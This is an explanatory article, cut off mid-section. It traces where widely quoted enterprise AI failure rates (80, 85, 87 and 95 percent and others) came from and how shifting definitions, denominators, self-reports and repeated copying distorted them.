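# How trustworthy are headline failure rates for enterprise AI deployments?

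## What do the headline figures claim, and what can "failure" mean?

Enterprise AI is the use of artificial intelligence in an organisation's own work, such as a bank's model that flags suspicious payments, a retailer's demand forecasts or a chatbot that answers customers. Since 2018, a few percentages for how often such projects fail have circulated in the business press and on the websites of firms that sell AI services. Each is a headline failure rate, a percentage that people quote without its definition of failure or its sample. Readers who follow the subject have probably seen 80, 85, 87, 95, 42 and 40 percent.

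The oldest figure comes from Gartner (2018), a research and advisory company, which predicted that through 2022, 85 percent of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes". According to a thread on Hacker Q&A, a question-and-answer forum, the claim that 87 percent of data science projects never reach production comes from a July 2019 article in the technology outlet VentureBeat. The 80 percent figure became associated with the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, in 2024, but RAND took the number from other people's research, as ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* noted.

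The other three all appeared in 2025. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a study from Project NANDA at MIT, reported that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. S&P Global (2025), a financial data company, reported that 42 percent of companies were abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production. Gartner (2025) forecast that over 40 percent of projects with AI agents would be cancelled by the end of 2027. AI agents are systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser or a database.

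| Figure | Body credited | Year | What the figure covers | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | RAND | 2024 | AI projects that "fail" | Repeated estimate |
| 85% | Gartner | 2018 | AI projects with erroneous outcomes, through 2022 | Forecast |
| 87% | VentureBeat | 2019 | Data science projects that never reach production | Repeated estimate |
| 95% | MIT's Project NANDA (Challapally and colleagues) | 2025 | Organisations with no return from generative AI | Measurement, from interviews and a survey |
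| 42% | S&P Global | 2025 | Companies that abandon most AI initiatives before production | Measurement, from a survey in late 2024 |
| 40% | Gartner | 2025 | AI agent projects that firms will cancel by the end of 2027 | Forecast |

Only two of the six figures are counts of past events, and both rely on what people in the companies told researchers. Gartner's 40 percent is a forecast that nobody can check until 2027 is over.

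Writers who passed the figures on tended to replace the original verb with "fail". Sbeglia Nin, in *Gartner*, used "will fail" in the headline and "cancelled" in the text, whereas Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) stayed closer to the forecast. Microsoft, citing a Gartner report on AI predictions, told its business customers that Gartner had "found" that 85 percent of AI use cases "will fail", which makes a prediction sound like a result. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presented an estimate that RAND had borrowed as a research finding. Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, a Fortune newsletter, gave the 95 percent figure its best-known wording, that 95 percent of generative AI pilots at companies "are failing".

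### From idea to return

An insurer might want software to draft replies to people who have made a claim. A small team first builds a proof of concept, a trial that tests whether the idea works at all. The team might run two hundred old letters through a language model and compare the drafts with the replies staff sent. If the drafts look good enough, the insurer runs a pilot, a limited trial with real users or real work before deciding whether to roll the tool out. Thirty claims handlers might use it for three months.

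Production comes next, meaning regular use in the firm's work. By then the insurer has had to connect the tool to its claims database, protect customers' data, train several hundred people and accept a monthly bill. The financial return, if there is one, comes last. Saving handlers twenty minutes a day does not raise profit until the insurer takes on more business with the same staff, spends less on outside help, or employs fewer people.

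Researchers divide this path into different stages. The abandonment figures in S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) come from a question about projects "in proof of concept" that companies abandon "before production", with no separate stage for pilots. Challapally and colleagues used three steps (investigated, piloted, successfully implemented), with no proof-of-concept stage. A project cancelled after three months with real users is therefore an abandoned proof of concept in the first study and a failed pilot in the second.

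### Six meanings of failure

Some projects never reach a pilot. An IT manager at a manufacturer told S&P Global in December 2024 that colleagues were "constantly pushing the brakes" on executives' AI plans because the benefits did not seem to cover the cost of integration. That may have been a mistake or good judgement, but the firm lost very little money by it. Many firms are in this position. When Gartner polled 3,412 webinar attendees in January 2025, 8 percent said their organisation had invested nothing in AI agents, and another 31 percent were waiting or unsure. A failure rate that covers all firms and counts every firm without a gain as a failure includes these firms.

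Abandonment, the decision to stop a project, is closest to what people ordinarily mean by failure, and analysts' surveys mostly ask about it. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* put the share of generative AI projects abandoned after proof of concept at half or more. Whether a stopped trial is a failure depends on what it was for. A drug company employee interviewed in Packt's *Why AI projects fail* pointed out that over 80 percent of vaccines fail too, and argued that a project hasn't necessarily failed if its model stays out of production. In 2018, Gartner advised expecting early AI projects to produce, at best, lessons for later, larger ones.

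The vaccine comparison works for a cheap trial that answers its question, but it works much less well for the cases Gartner described later. In those, a system looked affordable as a proof of concept, then ran up costs across thousands of users in production and was abruptly cancelled, sometimes while it was working and users valued it.

A project counted as a failure may also be unfinished. The Hacker Q&A thread lists a May 2019 survey by Dimensional Research and Alegion in which 78 percent of AI or machine learning projects "stall" at some stage before deployment, but a stalled project may start again. The 87 percent figure comes with the word "never", but a survey taken on a single date can show only the share of projects that had not reached production by then.

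A system can also reach production and still fail because staff don't use it. Gartner described technically excellent systems that few people adopt and whose use drops over time. Challapally and colleagues interviewed a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract analysis tool, but who kept drafting in ChatGPT because she found its output better. That purchase would count as a success if success meant reaching production.

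Failure can also mean that people use a system but it has no measured effect on profit. The usual measure is EBIT impact, the effect on a company's earnings before interest and taxes, which surveys normally ask respondents to estimate. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 37 percent attributed at least some EBIT impact to AI, while 80 percent said AI had improved their own productivity. It doesn't follow that AI fails to pay in 63 percent of companies, because people who reported no effect on company-wide profit still reported financial gains in particular functions, and "no measured profit" covers firms that lost money, firms that broke even and firms that never tried to work it out.

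A failure rate depends as much on the threshold for success as on what is measured. In S&P Global's survey, 74 percent of respondents saw a positive impact from generative AI on managing costs, while 46 percent said that no business objective had seen a "strong positive impact". The survey could therefore support a failure rate of 26 percent from the first answer or 46 percent from the second.

The last meaning of "failure" is wrong output, where the system runs but some of what it produces is false, biased or unusable. Gartner's 85 percent was a forecast of this kind of failure, covering errors caused by bias in data, algorithms or the teams that manage them. A system can produce wrong output and still succeed in every other sense. An IT manager in healthcare told S&P Global that AI had "tons of flaws" and needed constant checking, but was also "just way too useful". For that manager, AI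 is worthwhile if checking its output takes less work than doing the task by hand.

### How the counting changes the rate

Even when "failure" has a fixed meaning, the rate depends on whether the unit counted is a firm, a project, a pilot, a survey respondent or a single task. Rates in different units are not interchangeable. In S&P Global's survey, 42 percent of companies abandoned most of their initiatives, while companies scrapped an average of 46 percent of their proofs of concept. This Week Health's *AI Project Failures Surge to 42% as Companies Struggle to Scale* applied the company figure to projects. Built In's *Why Nearly 90% of Machine Learning Projects Fail* similarly applied the 87 percent figure for data science projects to machine learning models, although one project may produce dozens of models.

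The denominator of a failure rate is the group in which failures are counted. It might be all firms, all firms that considered a tool, or only those that tried one. Changing the denominator can change the rate a lot, even when the outcomes are the same.

The failure rate depends on which firms are counted. In an invented example, 60 of 100 firms consider an AI tool built for a particular task, 20 pilot it, and 5 report a lasting gain. These proportions match those that Challapally and colleagues reported for tools of this type. If failure means having no lasting gain, the failure rate is 95 percent across all 100 firms, 92 percent among the 60 that considered the tool (55 of 60), and 75 percent among the 20 that piloted it (15 of 20).

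All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A manager who wants to know how likely a pilot is to succeed needs the last one, which leaves out firms that never ran a pilot. The 95 percent figure is closer to a measure of how far successful use has spread. If 40 of the 100 firms ran pilots next year instead of 20, with the same one-in-four chance of a lasting gain, ten would succeed and the 95 percent would drop to 90, even though pilots were no more likely to work.

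The failure rate also depends on whether we count firms or pilots. If the 5 successful firms each ran four pilots and found one that worked, and the other 15 firms each ran one pilot that failed, then 30 of the 35 pilots failed. That is 86 percent, compared with 75 percent when we count firms.

If the time window for judging success or failure is short, slow projects look like failed ones. Challapally and colleagues looked for a return six months after the pilot, while the large firms they studied took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation. In the invented example, suppose 6 of the 15 disappointing pilots are still running at the time of the count. Excluding those until they finish leaves 14 completed pilots, of which 9, or 64 percent, failed.

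In a self-report, a person involved states the outcome and nobody measures it independently. S&P Global's question about abandoned projects began "To the best of your knowledge", which is fair because a manager may see only part of a company's work. Errors can go in either direction. People forget small projects that ended early, and they may describe the ones they championed too favorably.

Selection bias distorts results when the cases studied differ systematically from those left out. Challapally and colleagues surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and warned that organisations willing to discuss their difficulties with AI may differ from those that decline. They thought this could tilt the sample towards unusually experimental or unusually cautious firms, but could not tell which.

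A confidence interval is a range around a sample's result that accounts for chance in who was sampled. At the usual 95 percent level, if researchers drew many samples in the same way and computed a range from each, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true value. S&P Global gives a margin of 3 points either way for the main results of its survey of 1,006 people. Its 42 percent figure therefore has an interval of about 39 to 45 percent, and probably a little wider, because only respondents with AI in production or proof of concept answered the question. Small samples give much wider intervals. If the 20 piloting firms in the invented example were a random sample from a much larger population, their 75 percent failure rate would have an interval of roughly 53 to 89 percent. The interval accounts only for chance, so a survey of ten thousand conference guests would have a very narrow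 one but could still be wrong about firms that send nobody to conferences.

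## Where did the "80 percent" and "85 percent" figures come from?

Calculating a confidence interval takes a sample, and the best-known statements of the 80, 85 and 87 percent figures come without one.

### Gartner's 85 percent

In a press release on 13 February 2018, Gartner forecast that 85 percent of AI projects would deliver erroneous outcomes. The release covered a survey of chief information officers, the executives who run a company's IT, in which 4 percent had implemented AI and another 46 percent planned to. Most of the release is advice from early projects. Gartner advised companies to have outside experts pass their knowledge on to staff, because 53 percent of the organisations rated their own ability to mine and exploit data as "limited". The 85 percent forecast comes straight after that advice.

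Gartner gave no data or method for the number. The survey results in the release concern plans and skills. Only 4 percent of respondents had implemented AI, so most of the projects in the forecast did not exist yet. The forecast also covered only errors caused by bias. A bank's credit model that wrongly rejected applicants from certain districts would count towards the 85 percent even if the bank made money from it for years, but a chatbot that the bank dropped because it cost too much would not.

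In *Avoiding AI failure*, a section of a Packt technical book, the author suspected that Gartner's forecast lay behind the many articles claiming that 85 percent of AI and machine learning projects "fail to deliver", and attributed the change in wording to "poetic license". Microsoft credited its version, in which the projects "will fail", to a different Gartner document, the *Predicts 2019* report on AI. Gartner may therefore have used stronger wording for clients than for the press. Writers who left out "through 2022" turned a forecast with an end date into an ongoing failure rate.

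### An earlier 85 percent, for big data

A Gartner analyst had already applied the same number to another kind of project. "Big data" was the business term in the early 2010s for systems that store and analyse very large collections of data. In December 2014, the Wall Street Journal's *The Joys and Hype of Software Called Hadoop* (2014), about a popular program for such systems, quoted a recent Gartner report forecasting that through 2017, 60 percent of big-data projects would "fail to go beyond piloting and experimentation" and be abandoned. Gartner (2015) repeated the forecast in a press release the following September. Failure was fairly clearly defined here as a project ending at the pilot stage.

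The definition was missing by November 2017, when Asay (2017), in *85% of big data projects fail*, wrote for the technology site TechRepublic that Gartner had estimated "60% of big data projects fail". According to Asay, the Gartner analyst Nick Heudecker now considered that estimate "too conservative" and put the rate "closer to 85 percent". Heudecker had said this in a tweet, which was gone by April 2019, according to Axryd (2019). Axryd's article, *Why 85% of Big Data projects fail*, still repeated the figure and called it "a hard truth".

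Eight months later, a writer for INFORMS (2019), the American professional society for operations research and analytics, attached a method to the figure, calling 85 percent the "actual failure rate based on interviews with analysts in large organizations". Heudecker may well have drawn on conversations with clients, but the INFORMS passage doesn't include the number of interviews or a definition of failure.

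There is no direct evidence that the 85 percent figure in Heudecker's tweet led to the one in Gartner's AI forecast, though a link is plausible because they appeared only three months apart. The tweet's figure was for projects that fail and the forecast's was for projects with biased output, and the analyst quoted alongside the forecast was Jim Hare, not Heudecker. Both figures could reflect a shared sense inside Gartner that most data projects go badly, or the match could be a coincidence.

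People who repeated the figures certainly merged them. *Solving The Last Mile Problem For Data Science Project Success* (TheWAY, 2019), a July 2019 blog post, credited Gartner with 60 and then 85 percent for "data science projects", though neither figure was about those, and then immediately discussed AI. An interviewer in a Packt book described Gartner's 85 percent as covering "the broader data science and AI space". Anyone who doubted the AI figure and looked for support would have found a Gartner analyst who appeared to confirm it.

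### The 87 percent that never reach production

On 19 July 2019, VentureBeat (2019) published an account of a panel at its own conference with Deborah Leff, IBM's chief technology officer for data science and AI, and Chris Chapo, who ran data and analytics at the clothing retailer Gap. Early in the article, the writer asks why "only 13% of data science projects, or just one out of every 10" make it into production. The writer gives no source for the number and does not attribute it to either speaker. Thirteen percent is closer to one in eight than to one in ten. The 87% figure appears at the end, where Chapo offers three ways to avoid "becoming one of the 87%". His third is to get outside help, including from "folks like IBM".

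The article's one detailed case doesn't illustrate its statistic well, because the project reached production and so belongs with the 13 percent. Gap's data scientists had built a model that worked out which range of clothing sizes would meet demand, and an engineer rewrote it in Java and put it into use. Four years later, the company found that the model had been broken for three and a half of those years because nobody owned it.

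At least two surveys found a 13 percent figure that could be the source of the claim. In Karl Rexer's 2017 survey of data scientists, 13 percent said that their models always went into use. Datamation reported a Gartner survey in which 13 percent of organisations had deployed big-data systems, while 73 percent were investing in them or planned to. Neither result means that 13 percent of projects reach production. Rexer's 13 percent excludes a data scientist who saw nine models in ten go into use. Gartner's survey counted organisations, many of which had barely started. Nothing connects either survey to the panel, so the origin of the figure remains unknown.

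IBM (2021) still presented the figure as a research finding. In May 2021, it advertised a webcast about running AI on its mainframe computers by citing "A study by VentureBeat AI" that estimated that 13 percent of data science projects were in production. VentureBeat had published an account of a panel that included an IBM executive and ended with a recommendation to call IBM. IBM was in effect citing its own event appearance as outside research, probably without anyone at IBM noticing.

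The number also grew when The Next Web's *Why 90% of machine learning models never hit the market* (2021) credited VentureBeat with the claim that around 90 percent of machine learning models never reach production. The rounder number probably comes from VentureBeat's own loose phrase "one out of every 10".

The figure also appears in academic work. *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* (2022) opens with VentureBeat's 87 percent. It then cites a survey in which 77 percent of businesses found adopting big data and AI a challenge, another source in which 70 percent of companies reported little or no impact from AI, and two Gartner forecasts of 80 percent. The paper treats all of these as "low success rates", although one of the forecasts was that 80 percent of data science projects would "remain alchemy, run by wizards". The paper's own results come from a separate survey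 of people who work on such projects and don't depend on any of these numbers. But later authors can now cite a scholarly paper for the 87 percent, even though that paper's source is a magazine article with no data behind it.

### What RAND wrote in 2024

In August 2024, RAND published *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* by Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry. *AI Apocalypse*, an article from the same month, quotes the sentence that made the report famous: "By some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail". RAND added that this was twice the failure rate of corporate IT projects without AI.

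The report does not measure a failure rate. Its sections cover the interview methods, the findings from industry and academia, the recommendations and the two interview templates. The 80 percent figure is given as a reason to study the subject.

RAND does not say whose estimates it meant by "some estimates". A plausible source for "more than 80 percent" is a Fortune article published two years earlier, *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, though the match is circumstantial. In it, Kahn (2022) reported that business leaders in "a slew of recent surveys" had put the failure rate of AI projects at between 83 and 92 percent.

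Even if Kahn's article was the source, the figure is hard to trace further because he named none of the surveys. The article is a profile of Arijit Sengupta, the chief executive of Aible, which sells AI software and promised not to charge customers who didn't see a positive business impact within 30 days. Kahn cited the surveys in support of Sengupta's view that AI often fails to deliver the financial returns companies expect. Sengupta told him that the industry was "worse than gambling" in that respect. So "failure" probably meant a disappointing return, as judged by business leaders. The article dates from July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, so the surveys can't cover the generative AI projects to which people now apply the figure.

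RAND's own work was the interviews. IntuitionLabs' *Enterprise AI Deployment Failures and Outcomes in 2026* (2026), a review by a life-sciences AI consultancy, gives the breakdown: 50 people from industry and 15 from academia, between August and December 2023. All were data scientists or engineers who had built AI or machine learning models. From the industry interviews RAND identified five root causes of failure:

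- leaders who misjudge or miscommunicate what a project is for, or underestimate the time and cost of preparing data
- data too poor or too scarce to train a useful model
- technical staff who chase new technology for its own sake
- too little investment in the infrastructure needed to deploy and run a model
- problems beyond what AI could do at the time

According to *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026), 84 percent of the industry interviewees, or about 42 people, named leadership as the primary cause.

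Interviews like these are a good way to learn how projects go wrong. An engineer who has watched several projects collapse can explain the order in which things happened, which a tick-box survey wouldn't capture. But interviews can't show how often projects go wrong, just as interviewing 50 air accident investigators wouldn't show what share of flights crash.

The 84 percent also needs some care as evidence about causes, because RAND interviewed technical staff, who see their managers' mistakes more readily than their own. Interviews with executives might have produced a different list. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem* uses the figure to argue that the obstacles are mainly organisational, but it also cites a survey of 2,525 decision-makers in which firms with AI experience reported more trouble with technical fit than newcomers did.

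### How the copies changed RAND's claim

Some outlets, such as ITPro, copied the sentence carefully, but others did not. Tom's Hardware reported that AI projects fail at twice the rate of "non-AI technology-related startups", whereas RAND had compared them with IT projects inside companies. A start-up's failure usually means that the whole business closes, so the comparison no longer made sense.

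TechRadar's *Doomed to fail?* referred to "non-AI tech ventures" and added in its headline that most AI projects flop "within 12 months". The closest match in RAND's report is its advice that leaders commit each product team to a specific problem for at least a year. If the 12 months came from there, a recommendation about how long to work on a problem was misreported as a statistic about how quickly projects fail.

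The interview result also turned into a failure rate. Dataconomy (2025) reported in a December headline that 84 percent of AI projects fail and that technology isn't the reason. Both the number and the explanation match RAND's interviews, in which 84 percent of industry interviewees blamed leadership.

By 2026, some articles had changed the figure to 80.3 percent or given the research a new date. Valuebound's *AI Projects Fail in Enterprises*, a software company's blog post, says RAND reported that 80.3 percent of projects "deliver no measurable business value". Whitfield, on a business blog, credited the same 80.3 percent to a 2025 RAND analysis and added that companies had invested $684 billion in AI that year, of which over $547 billion had produced no documented return. Eighty percent of $684 billion is $547.2 billion, so it looks as though somebody multiplied total spending by the failure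 rate and presented the result as a separate finding. That calculation would be valid only if failed projects cost the same on average as successful ones. Foundry's *Leadership Drives Transformation Failure*, a trade magazine article, cites "RAND Corporation's 2026 research" and applies the 80 percent to corporate transformation programmes in general.

*80% AI Failure Rate* (2026), in MyBusinessFuture, a German magazine for mid-sized firms, has the most elaborate version. It describes a RAND "meta-analysis" (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) of 65 documented company projects over three years, but RAND's 65 were people, not projects. The article also divides the failures into three groups that add up to 80.3 percent. A sample of 65 projects can't produce that figure, because each project is worth about 1.5 percentage points and the closest possible results are 80.0 and 81.5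 percent.

| Outcome in MyBusinessFuture's version | Share claimed | Nearest whole number of 65 projects | Share that number gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned before production | 33.8% | 22 | 33.8% |
| In production, without the expected value | 28.4% | 18 | 27.7% |
| Running, but never recovered its costs | 18.1% | 12 | 18.5% |
| All failures | 80.3% | 52 | 80.0% |

Only the first share could come from a simple count of 65 projects. The total could not.

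A sample of 2,400 projects has also been attributed to RAND, but *The AI Failure Pattern Library* (Sneider, 2026) credits a study of more than 2,400 initiatives to a firm called Pertama Partners. The 80.3 percent figure may come from that study, since one decimal place would be normal for a sample that large, but no firm evidence links them. There is no sign of a RAND publication that contains the 80.3 percent figure, the 2,400 projects or the 65 case files. IntuitionLabs's September 2026 review, which included only figures retrieved from first-hand material, listed one RAND study, the 2024 interviews.

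### Why the figures spread

Many of the people who quote a high failure rate are selling something to people worried about failure. IBM used the 13 percent figure to attract an audience to a webcast. MyBusinessFuture follows its 80.3 percent figure with a 90-day plan. Sengupta accompanied his bleak view of the industry with a money-back promise from his own company. Gartner's 2018 release ended by pointing readers to a report for paying clients and a series of conferences.

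Whether or not it is right, consultants also have a commercial reason to repeat the usual explanation for the figure, which is that AI projects fail because of leadership, data and organisation. If so, the sensible response is to hire someone who can fix those things rather than wait for the technology to improve. The explanation may well be right, and RAND, which had no product to sell, reached a similar conclusion.

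Researchers and journalists have milder incentives. A single percentage gives a reporter a headline. It also gives an author studying why projects fail an opening sentence that shows the problem is large, more quickly than a paragraph about definitions would. RAND's report and the 2022 survey paper both used borrowed rates this way.

Favourable findings from the same sources are less well known. In October 2018, eight months after its forecast, Gartner (2018) reported that about 70 percent of 307 digital commerce organisations, all using or piloting AI, called their AI projects very or extremely successful. The survey was biased because it left out firms that had already given up on AI and relied on managers to grade their own projects. It is rarely quoted, even though it covered actual projects and the 85 percent figure was only a forecast.

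Errors survive because writers usually cite the latest copy instead of the original. Each copy has a newer date, so a writer in 2026 who wants a current figure will pick "RAND, 2025" over an August 2024 report that says "by some estimates". Errors spread faster when prominent outlets repeat them. Robert Wiblin, a podcaster, found that Fortune overstated the sample of the study behind the 95 percent figure from 2025 two- to threefold, that dozens of outlets repeated the error, and that Fortune never corrected it.

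Fifty articles that all depend on one tweet or press release add no evidence beyond that source, however long the figure has circulated. Although the 80, 85 and 87 percent figures are close, they don't corroborate one another, because they refer to different outcomes and none comes with a count of projects. Their persistence does suggest that people who work on these projects find them believable. That is weak evidence that disappointment is common, but it can't show whether the true rate is 80 percent or 50.

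The 80 and 85 percent figures lack a good source, but they could still be true. Companies may abandon or regret most of their AI projects, and only a proper count would show whether they do.

Some authors now treat the figure's persistence as a finding. *What Went Wrong with Data Lakes?* (2026), a paper on large stores of raw company data, compares the 85 percent for big-data projects from 2017 with a 2024 Gartner forecast that 80 percent of data and analytics governance initiatives will fail by 2027, and concludes that "the numbers have not improved". But the first number is an analyst's remark, the second is a prediction, and they concern different kinds of work. Rexer's survey is better evidence of a lasting problem, because he had asked data scientists the same question in successive surveys since 2009 and the answers had barely changed. His question was about whether models go into use,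 though, so the answers don't show how many of the unused ones would have been worth deploying.

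## What did the study behind "95 percent of pilots fail" measure?

The 95 percent figure comes from *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, a 26-page report from July 2025. Unlike the 80, 85 and 87 percent figures, it comes from researchers who interviewed companies and described their methods. Aditya Challapally, Chris Pease, Ramesh Raskar and Pradyumna Chari wrote the report with Project NANDA, which came out of MIT and develops technical standards for AI agents to find and work with one another.

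### Interviews, a survey and public announcements

Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. Executives answered questions about budgets, suppliers and results, while department heads described the tools they used every day and what frustrated them. The authors do not name the conferences or explain how they picked the 52 organisations.

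The researchers can't have learned much about failure from the public projects, because companies rarely announce failed pilots. The survey covered adoption, satisfaction and barriers, so the interviews are the main evidence on what became of pilots. A note under the central chart confirms that its figures are based on "individual interviews rather than official company reporting".

Three of the interview questions are directly relevant to the headline. The researchers asked executives how many generative AI pilots they had launched since January 2024, how many of those were now running at scale, and whether they had seen a measurable return from any deployment. The first two answers would give a success rate for pilots and the third would give the share of firms without a return, but the researchers published neither result.

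### The funnel

The study includes a funnel chart, which shows what share of organisations remain at each step from first interest to success. It separates general chatbots such as ChatGPT from task-specific tools, which a firm builds or buys for one kind of work, such as reviewing contracts. The chart gives percentages without counts, and its sample sizes varied by category, so the counts below only illustrate what the percentages would mean among 52 firms.

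| Step | General chatbots | Firms out of 52 | Task-specific tools | Firms out of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 42 | 60% | 31 |
| Piloted | 50% | 26 | 20% | 10 |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 21 | 5% | 3 |

Every percentage is a share of all organisations, so most of the 95 percent never piloted a task-specific tool. Among the 20 percent that did, a quarter succeeded. Wiblin compared the headline to saying that 95 percent of people on a dating app have failing marriages when most of them have never been on a date.

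The study itself used different denominators for the two kinds of tool. On the same page, it reported a success rate of about 83 percent for chatbots, which is roughly 40 divided by 50, the rate among firms that ran a pilot, and a "95% failure rate" for task-specific tools, which is the rate among all firms. Among firms that ran a pilot, the success rates were about 80 percent for chatbots and 25 percent for task-specific tools. Among all firms, they were 40 percent and 5 percent. Chatbots did much better on both measures, but mixing the two makes it look as though nearly every attempt at a task-specific tool failed.

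The 25 percent is still an inference. It assumes that the successful firms had all run pilots first and that the same firms answered at every step. Raynovich complained in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, a critique for the technology research firm Futuriom, that the chart comes with no explanation of either point. Both assumptions are reasonable because funnel charts normally work that way, but only the interview data could confirm them.

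### Two or three companies

Wiblin estimated that the 5 percent represents two or three companies, which would be 3.8 or 5.8 percent of the 52. If three firms succeeded and the 52 were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate across all organisations would run from about 2 to 16 percent. Among the ten or so firms that ran a pilot, three successes would give an interval of about 11 to 60 percent. If one executive at those three firms had answered more negatively, the success rate among the ten would have fallen from 30 percent to 20.

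The funnel could have drawn on all 205 people who were interviewed or surveyed, but this is unlikely because the study's note about individual interviews suggests the smaller sample. With the larger sample, about 10 of 41 piloting firms would have succeeded, and the interval for the success rate would be roughly 14 to 39 percent.

Challapally and colleagues printed no confidence intervals, although they wrote in their appendix that they had calculated them "where applicable" using the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data already collected.

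### Six versions of success

The authors describe success differently in different parts of the report.

| Part of the report | What success means | Group it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, first sentence | Any return at all (95 percent get "zero return") | Organisations |
| Summary, first paragraph | "Millions in value" | Pilots of integrated tools |
| Summary, second paragraph | The tool reached production | Organisations |
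| Note to the funnel | Users or executives remarked on a marked and sustained effect on productivity, profit or both | Organisations |
| List of myths about AI | AI tools are part of workflows at scale | Enterprises, meaning firms with over $100 million in revenue |
| Appendix | Use beyond the pilot, with measurable indicators | Not stated |

Suppose the insurer that wants software to draft replies to claimants rolls the tool out, and a year later a manager tells an interviewer that it still saves each handler twenty minutes a day. The tool passes the tests in the funnel note and the appendix, because it is in production, someone has remarked on a lasting gain in productivity, and minutes saved are a measurable indicator. But it hasn't brought in millions, and if profits haven't changed, the finance director would place the insurer among the firms with no measurable impact on profit and loss.

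"Zero return" is the strongest of the six and the least supported. A firm may have a return that nobody has measured. The head of procurement at a large drug company asked the researchers how to quantify the benefit of a tool that helped the team work faster and get scientists their equipment sooner. That firm could honestly report no measurable effect on profit while benefiting from the tool.

Other findings in the report also contradict "zero return". Forty percent of organisations had successfully implemented a general chatbot. Employees at more than 90 percent of the companies used personal AI tools for work, and the report says this unofficial use "often delivers better ROI [return on investment] than formal initiatives". It reconciles this with the headline by arguing that chatbots mainly improve individual productivity rather than profit. That distinction is fair in accounting, but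 the note to the funnel counts productivity gains as success for task-specific tools. The headline holds only if a productivity gain counts when it comes from a contract reviewer but not when it comes from ChatGPT.

The 95 percent is almost certainly 100 minus the 5 percent at the bottom of the report's funnel chart, because the report gives its "95% failure rate" directly beneath that chart. *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up* (Zava, 2026) goes slightly too far in concluding that nobody can reconstruct the number. However, the report doesn't explain how it gets from "no successful task-specific tool" to "zero return".

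### Success rates of 67 and 33 percent

Later in the report, Challapally and colleagues compared tools that companies bought with tools they built. Partnerships with outside suppliers "reached deployment ~67% of the time", against about 33 percent for internal builds. If both numbers are success rates, the overall rate has to be an average of them, weighted by how many projects were of each kind. With a share *w* of partnerships, the overall rate in percent is

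67*w* + 33(1 − *w*) = 33 + 34*w*.

Since *w* lies between 0 and 1, the result must be between 33 and 67 percent, so no mix of bought and built tools can produce the 25 percent in the funnel, let alone 5 percent.

Different tests for deployment and success could explain the gap. A tool in use would count as deployed but not as successful if no one had remarked on a lasting gain. This is harder to believe because the summary describes the same 5 percent simply as having "reached production".

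The 67 and 33 percent figures are more likely shares of deployments than success rates. The table that contains them (with 66 instead of 67) has the heading "% of Deployments", and the two numbers add up to about 100, as shares of a single total would. The authors also admitted that they "lack precise data on total initiative volumes", which they would need to calculate a success rate. If three task-specific tools succeeded, two bought and one built, the shares would be 67 and 33 percent. This is a guess, but it fits the funnel.

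A good deal of the advice to buy AI tools instead of building them goes back to this comparison. If the figures are shares of successful deployments, they may understate the advantage of buying, because Challapally and colleagues saw far more internal builds than purchases. In that case, the figures would also rest on a handful of cases. The researchers warned that firms that buy may be better at procurement or have different technical staff, so the difference might have little to do with whether the tool was bought or built.

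Estrada added an error when she reported that internal builds succeed "only one-third as often" as purchased tools. That would put the success rate of internal builds at about 22 percent, compared with 67 percent for purchased tools, but the study reported that purchased tools succeeded twice as often.

### The authors' caveats and their interest in agents

Much of this criticism draws on the authors' own warnings. They called the funnel figures "directionally accurate", which presumably means that the pattern is right but the exact numbers may not be. They noted that organisations define success differently, and that other improvements and the wider economy complicate any measurement of returns. They also said that six months after a pilot may be too early to judge a complex system, so they might be understating success. The first page of notes labels the findings preliminary. None of these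 caveats appears next to the sentence about 95 percent of organisations.

The authors also had a stake in the solution they recommended. They blamed stalled pilots on a "learning gap", meaning that most tools don't remember feedback or adapt to how a company works. They recommended AI agents with persistent memory and named three sets of technical standards that would support them, one from the AI company Anthropic, one from Google, and one from their own project, NANDA. They warned that companies were running out of time to choose suppliers, based on what 17 procurement and IT sourcing leaders had told them about the next 18 months.

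The evidence for the learning gap is mixed. In interviews, 66 percent of executives wanted systems that learn from feedback and 63 percent wanted systems that retain context. But when executives and users rated the barriers to scaling up, they put unwillingness to adopt new tools first and worries about the quality of the model's output second. In their summary, the researchers still play down model quality and call learning the core barrier.

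Wiblin said that all four authors were developing or selling agent technology, and he criticised them for not including a conflict-of-interest statement. The acknowledgements do name Project NANDA and describe what it builds, so a careful reader could work out the connection. Chari, one of the authors, is also the only reviewer named in the report.

Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, raised the same incentive and added that there was no indication NANDA had skewed its survey. That seems fair. Wiblin made his case in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, *'95% of AI Pilots Fail'* (2026), whose description is much harsher. It calls the statistic wrong "not by accident" and accuses the researchers of torturing their results, though Wiblin said in the episode that he was sure they believed in what they were building. An interest in agents could easily have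 shaped the diagnosis and the choice of which number to put first, but it would not explain why so few of the firms had a task-specific tool that worked.

### Werbach, Futuriom and MIT's reply

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted the most careful early criticism on LinkedIn within days. In Werbach (2025), *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, he described requesting the report through a form on the project's website, receiving nothing and finally finding it in someone else's post. After reading it several times, he still couldn't tell where the 95 percent came from. The interviews included a question about returns, and if 95 percent of respondents had answered that they had none, he would have expected the report to include that result. He asked Project NANDA to release the data or retract the report.

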